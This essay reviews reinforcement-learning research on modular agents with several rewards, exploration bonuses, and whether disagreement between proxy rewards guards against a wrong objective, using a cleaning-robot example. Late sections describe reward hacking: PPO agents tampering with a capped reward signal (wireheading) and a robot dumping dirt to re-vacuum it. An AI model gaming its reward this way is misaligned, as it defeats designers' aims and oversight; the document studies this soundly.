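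Every level has a set-point of 5, starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.004 each step. When the agent enters a cell, each level rises by the amount of its own resource in that cell, and the resources never run out. A run is one episode of 30,000 steps, so the agent has to learn while its levels are falling.

If the bell shape is an ordinary probability density, the published settings imply that the richest cell adds about 0.16 to a level per step, forty times what the level loses. An agent standing there would raise the level from 0.5 to 5 in about 30 steps. A tour of all four corners takes 40 steps and lowers each level by 0.16, which one step in the richest cell roughly restores. So the agent can easily keep its levels up once it knows where the resources are. Finding them is the hard part, because the amounts near the middle of the grid are practically zero.

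The single learner was a DQN with hidden layers of 1,024 units. The modular agent had four smaller networks with hidden layers of 500 units, one for each need, and added up their Q-values to choose an action. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Each module received the same input as the single learner, including the levels of all four needs, so it did not have the smaller state space that often helps modular agents.

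The rewards were different. The single learner's reward was the fall in

D = √(|h₁* − h₁|⁴ + |h₂* − h₂|⁴ + |h₃* − h₃|⁴ + |h₄* − h₄|⁴)

while the reward for module i was the fall in

Dᵢ = √(|hᵢ* − hᵢ|⁴) = (hᵢ* − hᵢ)²

The researchers judged both agents by a third quantity, Δ, which is the sum of the four absolute deviations, averaged over steps 15,000 to 30,000. A lower value is better.

They tuned the discount factor for the single learner, found that γ = 0.5 worked best, and used the same value for the modules. This favors the single learner in principle, but it may not have hurt the modules' performance much. Each module learns as if it alone controlled the agent, and a low discount factor limits the errors this causes.

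### Less need for random exploration

Both agents used epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε falling linearly from 1 to 0.01. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this decline from 1 to 10,000 steps. The agent takes about 300 random actions in the whole run when the decline lasts 1 step, and about 5,250 when it lasts 10,000.

The single learner improved as the exploration period got longer. The modular agent did about equally well with any period, and even when exploration declined over a single step, it matched or beat the best single learners. Δ covers only the second half of the run, so it doesn't count what an agent loses by acting at random early on. This favoured long exploration, but the single learner still did no better than the modular agent.

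Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the modules itself produces exploration, since an action that exploits what one module has learned can take the agent to states that are new to the others. The experiment is consistent with this, but it varied only the amount of random exploration, not the amount of conflict.

### A need stuck at 20

In the other main test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 from step 15,000 onward. Neither agent had encountered such a value before. The agent's actions could no longer change this level, so it contributed no further reward. The researchers wanted to see how well the agent would maintain the other three levels. They ran each agent 50 times, with an exploration period of 5,000 steps.

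Before the change, the modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the single learner, which first overshot its set-points. After the change, the modular agent kept its three remaining levels steady, while the single learner's levels were disrupted and did not clearly recover.

This is a narrow kind of change, because the resources stayed in the same places and an agent that had learned where they were never had to search for them again. It is more like the cleaning robot's gauge jamming than a wall being moved.

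The same four researchers tested agents in changing environments more directly in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They again compared modular agents with single learners on homeostasis, this time with increasing numbers of needs and in various simulated environments, some of them non-stationary. According to the abstract, the modular agents explored without an added exploration method, coped with the changes and "scaled gracefully" as the number of needs grew. Based on supporting analysis, the researchers attribute the agents' ability to cope with change and to scale to their exploration and to more efficient representation in the separate networks.

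### What the difference in rewards does

A single learner and a modular agent with the same signals should differ only in how they learn, but in the 2022 experiment they also learned from different inputs. The following arithmetic uses the published formulas and is not a result from the paper.

| Improvement | Single learner's reward | Module's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One deviation falls from 4 to 3, the other three are 4 | √1,024 − √849 ≈ 2.86 | 16 − 9 = 7 |
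| The same, but one of the other three is stuck at 15 | √51,393 − √51,218 ≈ 0.39 | 7 |
| One deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the other three are 0 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The same, but one of the other three is stuck at 15 | ≈ 0.00008 | 0.09 |

A level stuck at 20 has a deviation of 15. Raised to the fourth power, this is 50,625, far larger than the other terms under the square root. Reducing another deviation from 4 to 3 then gives the single learner about a seventh of the reward it did before, while the stuck level has no effect on the module's reward for the same change. Near the set-points, where a well-trained agent spends most of its time, the single learner's reward shrinks by a factor of about 1,100.

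Shrinking the rewards doesn't by itself make the task unsolvable. With the fourth deviation stuck at 15, the single learner's drive is approximately

225 + (sum of the other three deviations to the fourth power) / 450

This is still lowest when the other three levels are at their set-points. But a neural network's value estimates contain errors that could easily obscure a difference of 0.00008 between actions. The replay buffer may have made this worse. It could hold the whole run, so at least half of the stored experience always came from before the change, when the same improvements earned far larger rewards.

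So the choice of formula may explain part of the robustness result, but probably not all of it, because the value 20 was also an unfamiliar input. The module for the first need had never received a reward that depended on the fourth level, so its network could have learned to ignore that level. The single learner's rewards did depend on it, so its network had to respond to it, but had not been trained on a value of 20. If this second explanation is right, part of the robustness is a real advantage of separate rewards.

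The shrinking reward is a known feature of the theory, which Yoshida and colleagues call the "inhibitory effect of irrelevant drive". They regard it as realistic because experiments have found that animals value one resource less when they badly need another. The effect makes sense for a thirsty animal that can go and drink. In the clamping test, the agent could do nothing about the dominant need, and the effect left it with almost no reward for meeting its other needs.

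The formulas also affect how well each agent's training matched Δ, the experimenters' measure. Deviations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a total of 4, while four deviations of 2 give a total of 8, so the uneven state is better on Δ. The single learner's drive is 16 in the uneven state and 8 in the even one, so its reward favors the even state. The modules' drives add up to 16 in both. Under all three formulas, the best state has every level at its set-point, but before reaching it, the single learner trained on a worse proxy for Δ than the modules did.

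This probably matters less for exploration. The single learner's formula puts more emphasis on the most neglected need. If one deviation is 4 and another is 2, the single learner gets eight times as much reward for a small improvement in the larger one as for the same improvement in the smaller one, while the modules get only twice as much. That should steer the single learner toward its most neglected need, at least once it has learned where to meet it, and it is hard to see how this would make it need more random exploration.

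The single learner's reward for improving one need also shrinks as the number of needs grows. If N needs all have the same deviation δ, the reward for a small improvement in one of them is 2δ/√N per unit for the single learner and 2δ for the module. With four needs, the single learner gets half as much as the module, and with 16 it gets a quarter. If the 2023 single learners used the same formula, each added need weakened their reward for meeting any other. This would make learning harder for them and could explain some of the difference in scaling.

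### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair test would change one thing at a time. At least four controls are needed:

| Control | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| A single learner that receives the sum of the module rewards | Does the advantage come from the reward formula? |
| Four modules that all receive that same sum | Does it come from having several networks? |
| A single learner with a strong exploration method | Is exploration by conflict better than deliberate exploration? |
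| The same search for good settings for both agents | Did one agent simply have better settings? |

Training the single learner on the summed reward is the easiest control to run and perhaps the most informative. The learner would then earn 7 for reducing a deviation from 4 to 3, whatever the other levels were. If it kept its other levels steady after the fourth got stuck, the square root would have caused the earlier failure. If it still failed, the more likely explanation would be the unfamiliar input or some other benefit of separate networks.

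If values were stored in tables and the modules were updated towards the joint action, the modular agent and this single learner would rank actions identically. Any remaining difference must therefore come from the neural networks or from updating each module as if it alone chose the actions. Updating the modules towards the joint action would help to separate these two causes.

Giving all four modules the summed reward tests whether separate rewards help beyond the effect of having several networks. The 2022 modular agent had four networks with different random starting weights, and averaging over networks can reduce errors even when they all learn the same thing. If four modules with one shared reward did as well as four with separate rewards, separating the rewards would not have improved performance.

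In the 2022 paper, the researchers tested the single learner with many exploration periods, which partly addresses the role of exploration. But all of these periods ended by step 10,000, and the fourth level got stuck at step 15,000, so the single learner could not restart its exploration after the change. Restarting exploration helped the adaptive Q-learner of de la Rosa and colleagues in their goal-swapping grid. The single learner also had no bonus for visiting new places. The researchers chose the discount factor for the single learner alone, which biases the comparison against their own conclusion. They report no results for a summed reward or for modules with a shared reward.

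In the 2023 abstract, the single learners use "a single aggregate measure of success". That phrase could mean either a plain sum or the square-root formula, so it's unclear from this description alone whether the larger study removed the mismatch.

### Several learners with one reward

Other researchers have tested ensembles, which are agents with several learners but only one reward. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, combined five versions of DQN and trained them on 26 Atari games for a million steps each. Every 200,000 steps they changed the conditions, varying the reward and the probability (from 0 to 0.4) that the game would carry out a random action instead of the one the agent chose. In Frostbite, for example, the player normally earns a large bonus for entering an igloo. The modified reward left out this bonus and encouraged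 the player to keep jumping between ice plates.

Their agent gives more weight to ensemble members whose recent predictions have been accurate. If member i has a prediction error of Lᵢ, its reliability is

Rᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ/T)

where T controls how sharply the agent distinguishes between members. With T = 1, two members with errors of 1 and 2 have reliabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The agent smooths these numbers over time, uses them to weight the members' Q-values, and picks the action with the highest total. It also uses them to share out past experience, so that each member trains mainly on the experience it predicts best.

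The ensemble did best in 15 of the 26 games. Its win rate was 50.5%, compared with 16.3% for SUNRISE, an ensemble whose members all use the same algorithm, and 10.6% for Rainbow, a single agent that combines several improvements to DQN. An ensemble of Rainbow agents combined by the same weighting rule reached 22.6%, so the variety among the five DQN versions seems to have helped.

The weighting may not have mattered much, since the agent performed about as well when Jang and Kim chose members at random instead. They conclude that training varied members also contributed to the gain, though they still call the weighting the key factor. In some games, including Alien and Kangaroo, the ensemble was already strong in the first 200,000 steps, before anything had changed, so part of its lead came from better learning in general.

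An agent in a changing environment can evidently benefit from several learners even with only one reward signal. This weakens the case that separate rewards explain Dulberg and colleagues' result, although Jang and Kim's learners used different algorithms, whereas the four modules all used the same one.

Ensembles can also make learning worse. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that members of a varied ensemble that shares its data can learn much worse than an agent trained alone. They traced this to the small share of data that each member generates itself. If ten members take equal turns, nine tenths of the data each one learns from come from the others, and learning from such data is inefficient. Using a larger replay buffer or a smaller ensemble either didn't reliably help or gave up the benefits of having an ensemble. A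 method that trains the members' internal representations across the ensemble showed promise.

Dulberg and colleagues' modules are in a similar position, because each one learns from actions chosen by summing the outputs of all four. They see this as an advantage, since it takes modules to places they wouldn't otherwise have gone. Lin and colleagues found a drawback in the same arrangement. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. On a small grid where the main difficulty is finding four resources, wide coverage helps a lot, and a module can learn the value of a nearby resource without much data of its own. This may not hold in a game that demands long sequences of precise actions.

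Splitting up the computation is another way to build a modular agent with one reward. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained agents to steer to a target in a virtual plain. The target was visible for only 0.3 seconds, and the agent earned a reward only if it stopped within 65 centimetres of the target. The plain had no landmarks, so the agent had to estimate its position from its own commands and from noisy observations of its speed.

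Each agent had a network that chose actions (the actor) and one that estimated their value (the critic). Both networks came in two versions. In the modular version, one part of the network kept track of the agent's position and passed its estimate to another part. In the holistic version, a single network did everything. Zhang and colleagues trained every combination of actor and critic on 10,000 trials with eight random seeds, then froze the networks and changed the task. In one test, the same joystick command moved the agent 1.5 or 2 times as fast as before. In another, the agent was pushed off course for a second.

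Agents with a modular critic learned faster and coped better with both changes. The fully modular agent did best when the controls changed, probably because it had learned to rely on the more accurate of its two sources of information, which in training was the observed speed. The holistic agent relied more on the less accurate source, which made it worse at the original task but better than the modular agent at some other tasks.

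Because the networks are frozen, this experiment tests how well a policy carries over to new conditions, not how fast an agent relearns. The moment after the fourth level jumps to 20 is a similar test. The modular agent coped better in both experiments, but Zhang and colleagues designed their agent's structure to fit the task and used one reward throughout. Their results also show that the same structure can help with one change and hurt with another.

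### Later work on homeostatic agents

Researchers have since extended homeostatic reinforcement learning. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) moves it from a grid with discrete steps to continuous time and space, with an agent that learns where resources are as it explores. Yoshida and colleagues also describe agents that learn from images and a physical robot that learns to regulate its internal state. Both works mention the modular agent favorably, and the 2025 review singles out the 2023 paper as especially interesting, but the review summarises the original result and reports no replication.

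The review gives a reason to expect exploration to be harder with several needs than with one. An agent that has found water should keep using it, because it will get thirsty again, but it also has to leave the water to look for food. Yoshida and colleagues suggest helping the agent with intrinsic rewards, such as a reward for reaching unexplored states. The modular agent in the 2022 experiment apparently succeeded without them. Comparing a modular agent with a single learner that has an intrinsic reward would therefore test the claim on a problem where both approaches should help.

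### From needs to proxies

No module in Dulberg and colleagues' grid could earn reward for something worthless. Raising a level towards 5 was always something the experimenters wanted, and they calculated Δ from the same four levels that determined the rewards. Rewarding worthless behaviour is the main danger with proxies, so the result applies to them only under further conditions.

One condition is that conflict between the signals must lead the agent to places that matter. The four needs conflict because their resources are in different corners, and the agent must visit them all to do well. The cleaning robot's dust and complaint signals, however, may conflict because one of them is wrong. If the dust module sends the robot to the loading bay and the complaint module sends it back to the corridors, the robot sees more of the building, but its time in the loading bay is useful only if it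 learns something there that improves the cleaning elsewhere.

The signals may also have to lose value as the agent satisfies them. Once a module's level reaches 5, going higher brings a negative reward, so the module stops favouring moves towards its corner and the other modules take over. Dust doesn't lose value in this way, because the robot gets as much reward for the thousandth gram as for the first. If the loading bay never runs out of dust, the dust module can keep outweighing the others, and the modular agent will stay there just as a single learner would.

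The company could give the proxies set-points, for example by rewarding the robot for dust only up to 200 grams a day. The robot would then have to earn any further reward in other ways. But such a limit does not guarantee good behavior. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines a homeostatic reward with a provable cap on the total an agent can earn, in a setting where the agent can tamper with the reward signal instead of doing its task (wireheading). The best possible policy tampers once or twice per episode and still solves the task, but agents trained with PPO tampered and failed to learn the task. The failure therefore came from the learning process, since maximizing the capped reward would have produced a much better policy.

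The clamping test carries over least well. If the robot's dust sensor jams and gives the same reading at every step, a plain weighted sum adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the rewards for area and complaints keep their full effect. A single learner trained on that sum would avoid the shrinking rewards that the square root produced, though it might still perform worse if the jammed reading was also one of its inputs.

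A sensor that starts reading too high on carpet is more dangerous than one that gets stuck. The stuck need gave no reward for any action, so its module contributed less and less as it learned this. A faulty dust sensor would keep rewarding the robot, and its module would learn to send the robot to the carpet. Adding up the modules' values would include that error at full weight, and the 2022 experiment did not test whether the other modules could outweigh it.

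## Whether conflicting signals make an agent explore

The modular agent in the experiment by Dulberg and colleagues needed very little random exploration, and they suggested that conflict between its modules took the place of it. The argument has four premises:

1. In many states, the signals have different best actions.
2. Control of the agent passes from one signal's module to another's.
3. A module that isn't in control still learns from the places where the agent goes.
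4. What it learns there is useful after the environment changes.

Any one of these can be false while the others hold.

### Where the argument can fail

Conflict doesn't keep an agent exploring when its signals favor the same actions. The dust signal and the inspector's score are both highest when the robot cleans the whole building, so once its modules have learned this, they choose the same actions and the robot stops trying others. The modules may differ early on, while their estimates are inaccurate, but that conflict fades over the months of training before the builders arrive.

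Signals can also conflict while the same one always determines the agent's action. For example, an agent might choose actions by adding up the values from two modules. If module 1's best action leads its second-best by more than the difference between module 2's highest and lowest values, the agent takes module 1's best action. With dust values of 50, 40 and 0 for three actions and complaint values of 0, 6 and 8, the dust module's best action leads by 10 and the complaint values differ by at most 8, so the agent takes the first action. If this holds in every state, the agent acts as if it had only the dust signal.

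The modules also have to learn from actions they wouldn't have chosen. Q-learning allows this but PPO doesn't, so a PPO learner for complaints could make little use of a day that a dust learner spent in the loading bay. Even learners that can use such data learn unevenly from it. McLeod, Lo and colleagues point out in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2021) that when many learners share one stream of experience, each in effect minimizes its error where the agent goes most often. A change in the agent's behavior therefore changes the problem that every learner is solving.

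Finally, the change may have nothing to do with the places the agent has seen. If dust and complaints keep the robot moving between the loading bay and the corridors, and the builders then open a new wing, the robot will have learned nothing on its rounds about what is in that wing. Knowing more rooms also doesn't help much if its wheels wear down. It does help if the builders close the loading bay and the robot already knows its way around the corridors.

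If all four premises hold, the agent will learn more about its environment than one that is trained on a single signal and never explores on purpose. That is a weak baseline, because designers have many ways to make a single-signal agent explore.

### Several signals, or needs that run down?

Suppose one module assigns the lobby a value of 5, another assigns the canteen a value of 4, and the robot always goes to the place with the highest value. If these values never change, the robot goes to the lobby every time. The modules conflict at every step, but the conflict produces no exploration.

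Now suppose each visit to a room lowers its value by 1 and each step spent elsewhere raises it by 1. The robot goes to the lobby, whose value drops to 4 while the canteen's rises to 5. It then goes to the canteen, the values swap back, and it alternates between the two rooms forever. The robot keeps moving because the values fall and recover, which doesn't require two modules. A single reward for cleaning up dust that settles again would have the same effect.

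In the 2022 experiment, both the modular agent and the single learner had needs that ran down, so such needs alone can't explain the difference between them. The modular agent's advantage may still depend on them. Testing this would require training both kinds of agent with needs that run down and again with signals that don't, and the experiment did only the first. If the advantage disappeared in the second case, a designer using ordinary proxies such as dust and complaints shouldn't expect it.

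An agent can also move around without finding anything new. A robot that alternates between two rooms it knows will detect changes along its route, but the alternation gives it no added incentive to open a door it has never tried.

### Paying the agent to explore

The deliberate method is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself for novelty, surprise or learning, to the task reward:

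r = r_task + λ r_int

The weight λ sets how much exploration counts. A simple intrinsic reward for entering a state is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited it. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the reward shrinks by design. In environments with too many states to count, designers often use random network distillation (RND). One neural network learns to predict the output of another network, whose random weights never change, and the agent's intrinsic reward is the prediction error. The error tends to be large for observations unlike any the agent has had before.

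The weight on intrinsic reward, λ, is hard to choose. Suppose the cleaning robot's usual round earns 10 units of task reward and 2 of intrinsic reward a day, while wandering around a storeroom where people keep moving the boxes earns 3 and 12. With λ = 1, the totals are 12 and 15, so the robot stays in the storeroom, as it would for any λ above 0.7. If people stopped moving the boxes, the novelty would wear off and the robot would go back to its round, but each change keeps the intrinsic reward high.

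Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), built a small navigation task. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent at a goal at the top of the map, while objects appeared at random positions along a corridor at the bottom. An agent given an intrinsic reward by random network distillation (RND) did worse than one with no intrinsic reward, because the corridor distracted it.

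Designers usually try several values of λ and keep the best, but the best value varies from task to task and may change during training. In tests on selected Atari games, Chen and colleagues found no weight that helped consistently. Giving the two rewards about equal influence improved the score in James Bond and lowered it in Yars' Revenge. One could not guess the right weight from the game either, since a high weight worked better than a low one in James Bond, which has a reputation for needing little exploration.

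Their solution, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), replaces the fixed weight with a constraint. The agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Since nobody knows that maximum in advance, EIPO trains two policies in alternation. One learns from task reward only. The other, the mixed policy, learns from

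(1 + α) r_task + r_int

and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts α by

α ← α − η [J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task policy)]

where J_task is an estimate of the task return and η is a step size. In the storeroom example, the mixed policy earns 3 and the task policy 10. With η = 0.1, α rises from 0 to 0.7. The usual round is now worth 1.7 × 10 + 2 = 19 to the mixed policy and the storeroom 1.7 × 3 + 12 = 17.1, so the robot returns to work. Before either policy has found any task reward, both returns are zero, and nothing holds exploration back.

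On 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that a method beats an agent trained on task reward alone. For RND it was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52, so an agent with the bonus was about as likely to do worse as better. For EIPO with the same bonus it was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). In most games α rose during training, shifting the agent from exploration to exploitation. In Carnival, α fell towards the end and the score jumped. A schedule that steadily reduced exploration might have missed this improvement.

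The games kept the same rules throughout, so these results don't show how well EIPO works when the environment changes. The constraint also treats the task reward as the real objective. If the task reward is the dust proxy, EIPO holds the robot to the policy that collects the most dust, whether or not that is the best way to clean.

### Bonuses that drift as the agent learns

An intrinsic reward for novelty makes the agent's rewards non-stationary even if nothing in the building changes. The same corridor earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, and nothing the agent observes explains the difference. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) addresses this by giving the agent its visit counts as an input. The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent observes, just as the reward for docking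 is once the robot can see its battery level. However, adding the counts makes the set of states much larger.

One test of the idea used a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated moves. No agent reached it without a bonus. With a bonus but no counts, agents trained with PPO and two related algorithms fell well short of the best possible score, but they came close to it when they were also given the counts. Another test used DeepSea, a grid in which the agent has to get a long run of moves right, and compared the approach with a rival method that trained separate policies for exploring and exploiting. On the largest grid, 30 × 30, a DQN given the counts scored 0.42, while the best version of the rival scored 0.10. But with PPO on a 24 × 24 grid, the rival scored 0.63 and the agent given the counts only 0.07, so the benefit depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

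Another weakness of counts in a changing environment is that they don't reset when a wall moves. A room the robot has entered 10,000 times earns a bonus of 0.01 however much it has changed.

McLeod and colleagues designed an agent with many learners, each predicting the return of a different fixed policy for that learner's own signal. The agent's only reward at each step is the total amount by which the learners adjust their weights. This reward is high while the predictions are poor and, in a simple fixed world, shrinks towards zero as they become accurate. If the world changes and makes the predictions wrong, the reward should rise again. This is a deliberate version of exploration by conflict, because the agent goes where its learners have the most to learn rather than wherever their disagreements happen to take it.

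Such a reward drifts constantly, and McLeod and colleagues handle this by splitting each value into two parts. Successor features predict what the agent will encounter if it follows a given policy, and a separate set of weights records what each thing is currently worth. When the rewards drift, only the weights have to change. McLeod and colleagues prove that learning converges faster with this split than with a standard method, but the advantage depends on the environment's dynamics staying the same. If the builders move a wall, the successor features also become out of date.

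### Many mixtures in one agent

Training can also use many values of λ at once instead of choosing one. Never Give Up, which DeepMind published in 2020, trained a family of policies that ranged from pure exploitation (λ = 0) to strong exploration. A single network represented all of them and took the policy's index as an input. The intrinsic reward combined novelty within the current episode with novelty over the agent's whole training. The policies shared their experience, so the one rewarded only for the game score could learn from places that the exploratory ones had reached.

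Its successor, Agent57, also from 2020, made two relevant changes. It learned the values of the task reward and the intrinsic reward with separate networks and added them, which makes it a modular agent in the sense used here. It also chose a policy for each episode with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and favours those that have produced good results, in this case high recent game scores. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set.

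Agent57 therefore meets the first three premises by design. Its two signals favour different actions, the bandit switches between mixtures of them, and every policy learns from the shared data. Because the bandit uses only recent scores, it could in principle return to exploratory policies after the environment changes. Agent57's success on Atari isn't evidence that it would, because the games don't change.

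The bandit switches only between episodes. *When should agents explore?* (2022) studies agents that switch between exploring and exploiting within an episode. It argues that almost all existing methods use one way of behaving that changes gradually at best, while animals and people switch between distinct modes. The paper compares different mode lengths and triggers for switching, and calls its Atari results promising but initial. A trigger that responds to events would suit a changing building. For example, the robot could start exploring when its reward over the last hour falls well below what it predicted, and it wouldn't need a second reward signal.

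### Exploring to serve many rewards

The methods described so far use exploration to do better on one task reward. *Multi-Reward Best Policy Identification* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) studies how an agent should explore when it must find the best policy for each reward in a known set. A company faces this problem when it has several proxies and doesn't yet know which to trust.

They prove a lower bound on the exploration time. To be wrong with probability at most δ, an agent needs at least about T* log(1/δ) steps when δ is small, where

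1/T* = max over ω of [ min over r and M′ of Σ ω(s, a) · KL(s, a) ]

Here ω(s, a) is the share of its time that the agent spends on action a in state s. M′ is an alternative environment in which reward r would have a different best policy, and KL(s, a) measures how quickly trying a in s would distinguish M′ from the real environment. The agent chooses ω, and the combination of reward and alternative environment that is hardest to rule out determines how much time the agent needs.

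Adding a reward to the set means the formula takes its minimum over more cases, so 1/T* can only fall or stay the same. The lower bound on the time needed to find the best policy for each of two proxies is therefore at least as high as the bound for either proxy alone. Any extra time gives the company a policy ready for each proxy.

For larger problems, Russo and Vannella use neural networks that learn action values for every reward from the same data. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one reward to explore for, with probability proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is its current estimate of the smallest loss from choosing a wrong action under that reward. This favors rewards with a small Δ because the agent needs more data to identify their best actions. If Δ is 0.1 for one reward and 0.2 for another, the agent picks the first 80% of the time.

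In one test, a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it near a given position. The agent explored with five target positions, and the experimenters measured the share of steps that would have earned a reward, both for those five positions and for five new ones. The table shows averages over 30 runs of 150,000 steps.

| Method | Five known positions | Five new positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
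| Exploring for all five rewards | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| RND | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Disagreement between learned models | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Part of this huge lead reflects better information, because the rivals explored without access to the rewards. The new positions were probably easier, because the known ones included the two extremes. On a version of DeepSea with 30 possible goals, the multi-reward agent had visited almost all of them after 100,000 steps, while RND had missed an average of 0.3 goals and the disagreement method 11.5. When the experimenters scored the same data on rewards that the agent hadn't explored for, all the methods did about equally well. Knowing several rewards can thus direct exploration very effectively towards those rewards, and sometimes towards similar ones. The environments in these tests had fixed dynamics, and the agent explored for each reward by design, not because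 the rewards conflicted.

Combining exploration rewards can help too. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents in mazes using six kinds of intrinsic reward, including novelty, which is higher for rarely visited states, and information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's model of the maze. They scored the agents on how fast they discovered all the states, how accurate their models became, and how evenly they spread their visits. Visiting states evenly best prepares an agent for change, because it minimises the expected time before the agent returns to any given state.

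Across 135 classes of maze, rewarding information gain was best on average for discovery and model accuracy, and rewarding novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. An agent rewarded equally for both came close to the best score on all three measures. The mixture matters because agents that seek only information try every action, including those that keep sending them back to the same easily reached room, while agents that seek only novelty can overlook side branches. This is good evidence that two signals can produce better exploration than one, but the agent learned from their sum, without separate modules, and neither signal was a proxy for a designer's further aim.

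### Exploration when the environment really changes

Direct evidence on changing environments comes mainly from agents with one task reward. Akgül and colleagues modified PPO so that its value network, the critic, outputs a probability distribution over values instead of a single estimate. When the dynamics change, the critic meets unfamiliar data and its uncertainty should rise. The algorithm uses this in choosing which actions to reinforce. PPO normally relies on an action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's average action. Their version, evidential PPO, uses

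mean advantage + κ × standard deviation of the advantage

so an action with an uncertain outcome gets a bonus, and κ sets its size.

They tested it on two simulated robots, one with four legs and one with two. In one set of experiments, the friction of the floor changed every 500,000 steps, through 15 values from 0.5 to 4.0 or in reverse. In the other, some of the robot's joints lost their strength a quarter at a time until they stopped working, then regained it in the same way. The table gives the average return during training over 15 runs of each experiment.

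| Method | Changing friction | Failing joints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2,406 | 2,133 |
| PPO variant designed to preserve plasticity | 2,279 | 2,184 |
| Evidential PPO without the bonus | 2,658 | 2,643 |
| Evidential PPO with the bonus (two versions) | 2,962 and 2,908 | 2,781 and 2,828 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of exploration, which added 9–11% with changing friction and 5–7% with failing joints. The new critic alone added about 10% and 24% over plain PPO, respectively, so with failing joints most of the improvement came from better learning, not exploration. When both back legs of the four-legged robot failed, the average return was slightly lower with the exploration bonus than without it. Akgül and colleagues also report that results are sensitive to κ, and a designer can't tune κ for a change before it happens.

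Reactive exploration, the method that Steinparz and colleagues proposed, detects change through failed predictions. The agent learns to predict its next observation and its next reward, and it trains on

α × (error in the predicted observation) + β × (error in the predicted reward) + λ × (task reward)

with weights that add up to 1. The reward error is half the squared difference. Suppose the canteen used to earn the robot 2 and now earns nothing. On its first visit after the change, the error is ½ × 2² = 2. When the prediction has dropped to 1, the error is 0.5, and when it reaches 0 the bonus is gone. The robot gets an extra reason to investigate the canteen for just as long as its beliefs about it are wrong.

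In one test, the colours of the background and the items in a simple world swapped every 500,000 steps. Plain PPO failed whenever the colours were swapped and recovered as soon as the original ones returned. With α at 0.85 and the task reward weighted at 0.15, PPO adapted to the new colours. Steinparz and colleagues found that the agent explored too little with a much lower α and did nothing but explore with a much higher one, so choosing the weight remains a problem. They report p-values below 10⁻⁸, but they calculated them from many points along only five training runs. Points from the same run aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that, though the contrast between failure and recovery is clear.

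Prediction errors arise only where the agent goes. If a short cut opens in a part of the building that the robot has stopped visiting, none of its predictions fail and it gets no bonus. An agent that keeps visiting every area evenly has the advantage here, and so might a modular agent whose needs keep it moving. These experiments did not compare a modular agent with evidential PPO or reactive exploration, so they do not show which explores better.

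### Disagreement between proxies as a bonus

A designer with several proxies could also reward the agent for visiting states where the proxies disagree. This resembles the established disagreement method, which Russo and Vannella used as a comparison. In that method, the agent trains several models of its environment and gets an intrinsic reward where their predictions differ. The models all estimate the same thing, so their predictions converge as data accumulate, and the agent moves on to other states.

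Proxies don't converge in this way. Suppose that, on a common scale, the loading bay scores 5 on dust and 1 on complaints, while the corridors score 3 on both. The average is 3 in both places. A bonus equal to the difference between the two scores adds 4 in the loading bay and nothing in the corridors. It will still add 4 after a thousand visits, so the robot would stay in the loading bay for the same reason it stayed in the storeroom with the moving boxes.

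The closest peer-reviewed work uses estimated rewards instead of fixed proxies. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liang, Shu and colleagues trained several reward models on preferences between pairs of clips of a simulated robot's behavior. A program, instead of a person, chose between the clips according to the task's true reward. They added the standard deviation of the models' outputs to the reward as a bonus, and the robot learned its tasks with fewer preferences and fewer steps. In that setting the bonus can shrink, because every new preference reflects the same true reward and helps bring the models into agreement. The weight on the bonus also declined over time.

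The difference suggests that exploring places where proxies disagree is worthwhile only when there is some other source of evidence about the true objective. Suppose an inspector checks the floors every Friday. If a robot has spent the week in places where dust and complaints conflict, the inspector can judge the results, and the company learns which proxy to trust there. The bonus for exploring those places should then end. Without the inspector or similar evidence, the company can't learn which proxy is wrong, however often the robot visits them.

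## Whether disagreement between proxies protects against a wrong reward

A company that has no inspector might still use disagreement between its proxies as a warning sign, provided the proxies go wrong in different places. A policy that exploits an error in one proxy should then score badly on another, so a rule that avoids policies with such uneven scores should also avoid reward hacking. Every proxy goes wrong somewhere, but whether proxies that measure different things go wrong in different places may vary from one set of proxies to another.

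### A dust bin that tips over

Suppose the cleaning robot gets a new dust bin that it can empty onto the floor. It now has three policies: clean the building, dump its dirt and vacuum it up again, or roam the corridors. The company can't see the true returns, but it has three proxies for them.

| | Clean | Dump and re-vacuum | Roam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True objective | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Dirt entering the bin | 10 | 30 | 2 |
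| Area covered | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Fall in visible dust | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the three proxies | 24 | 33 | 12 |

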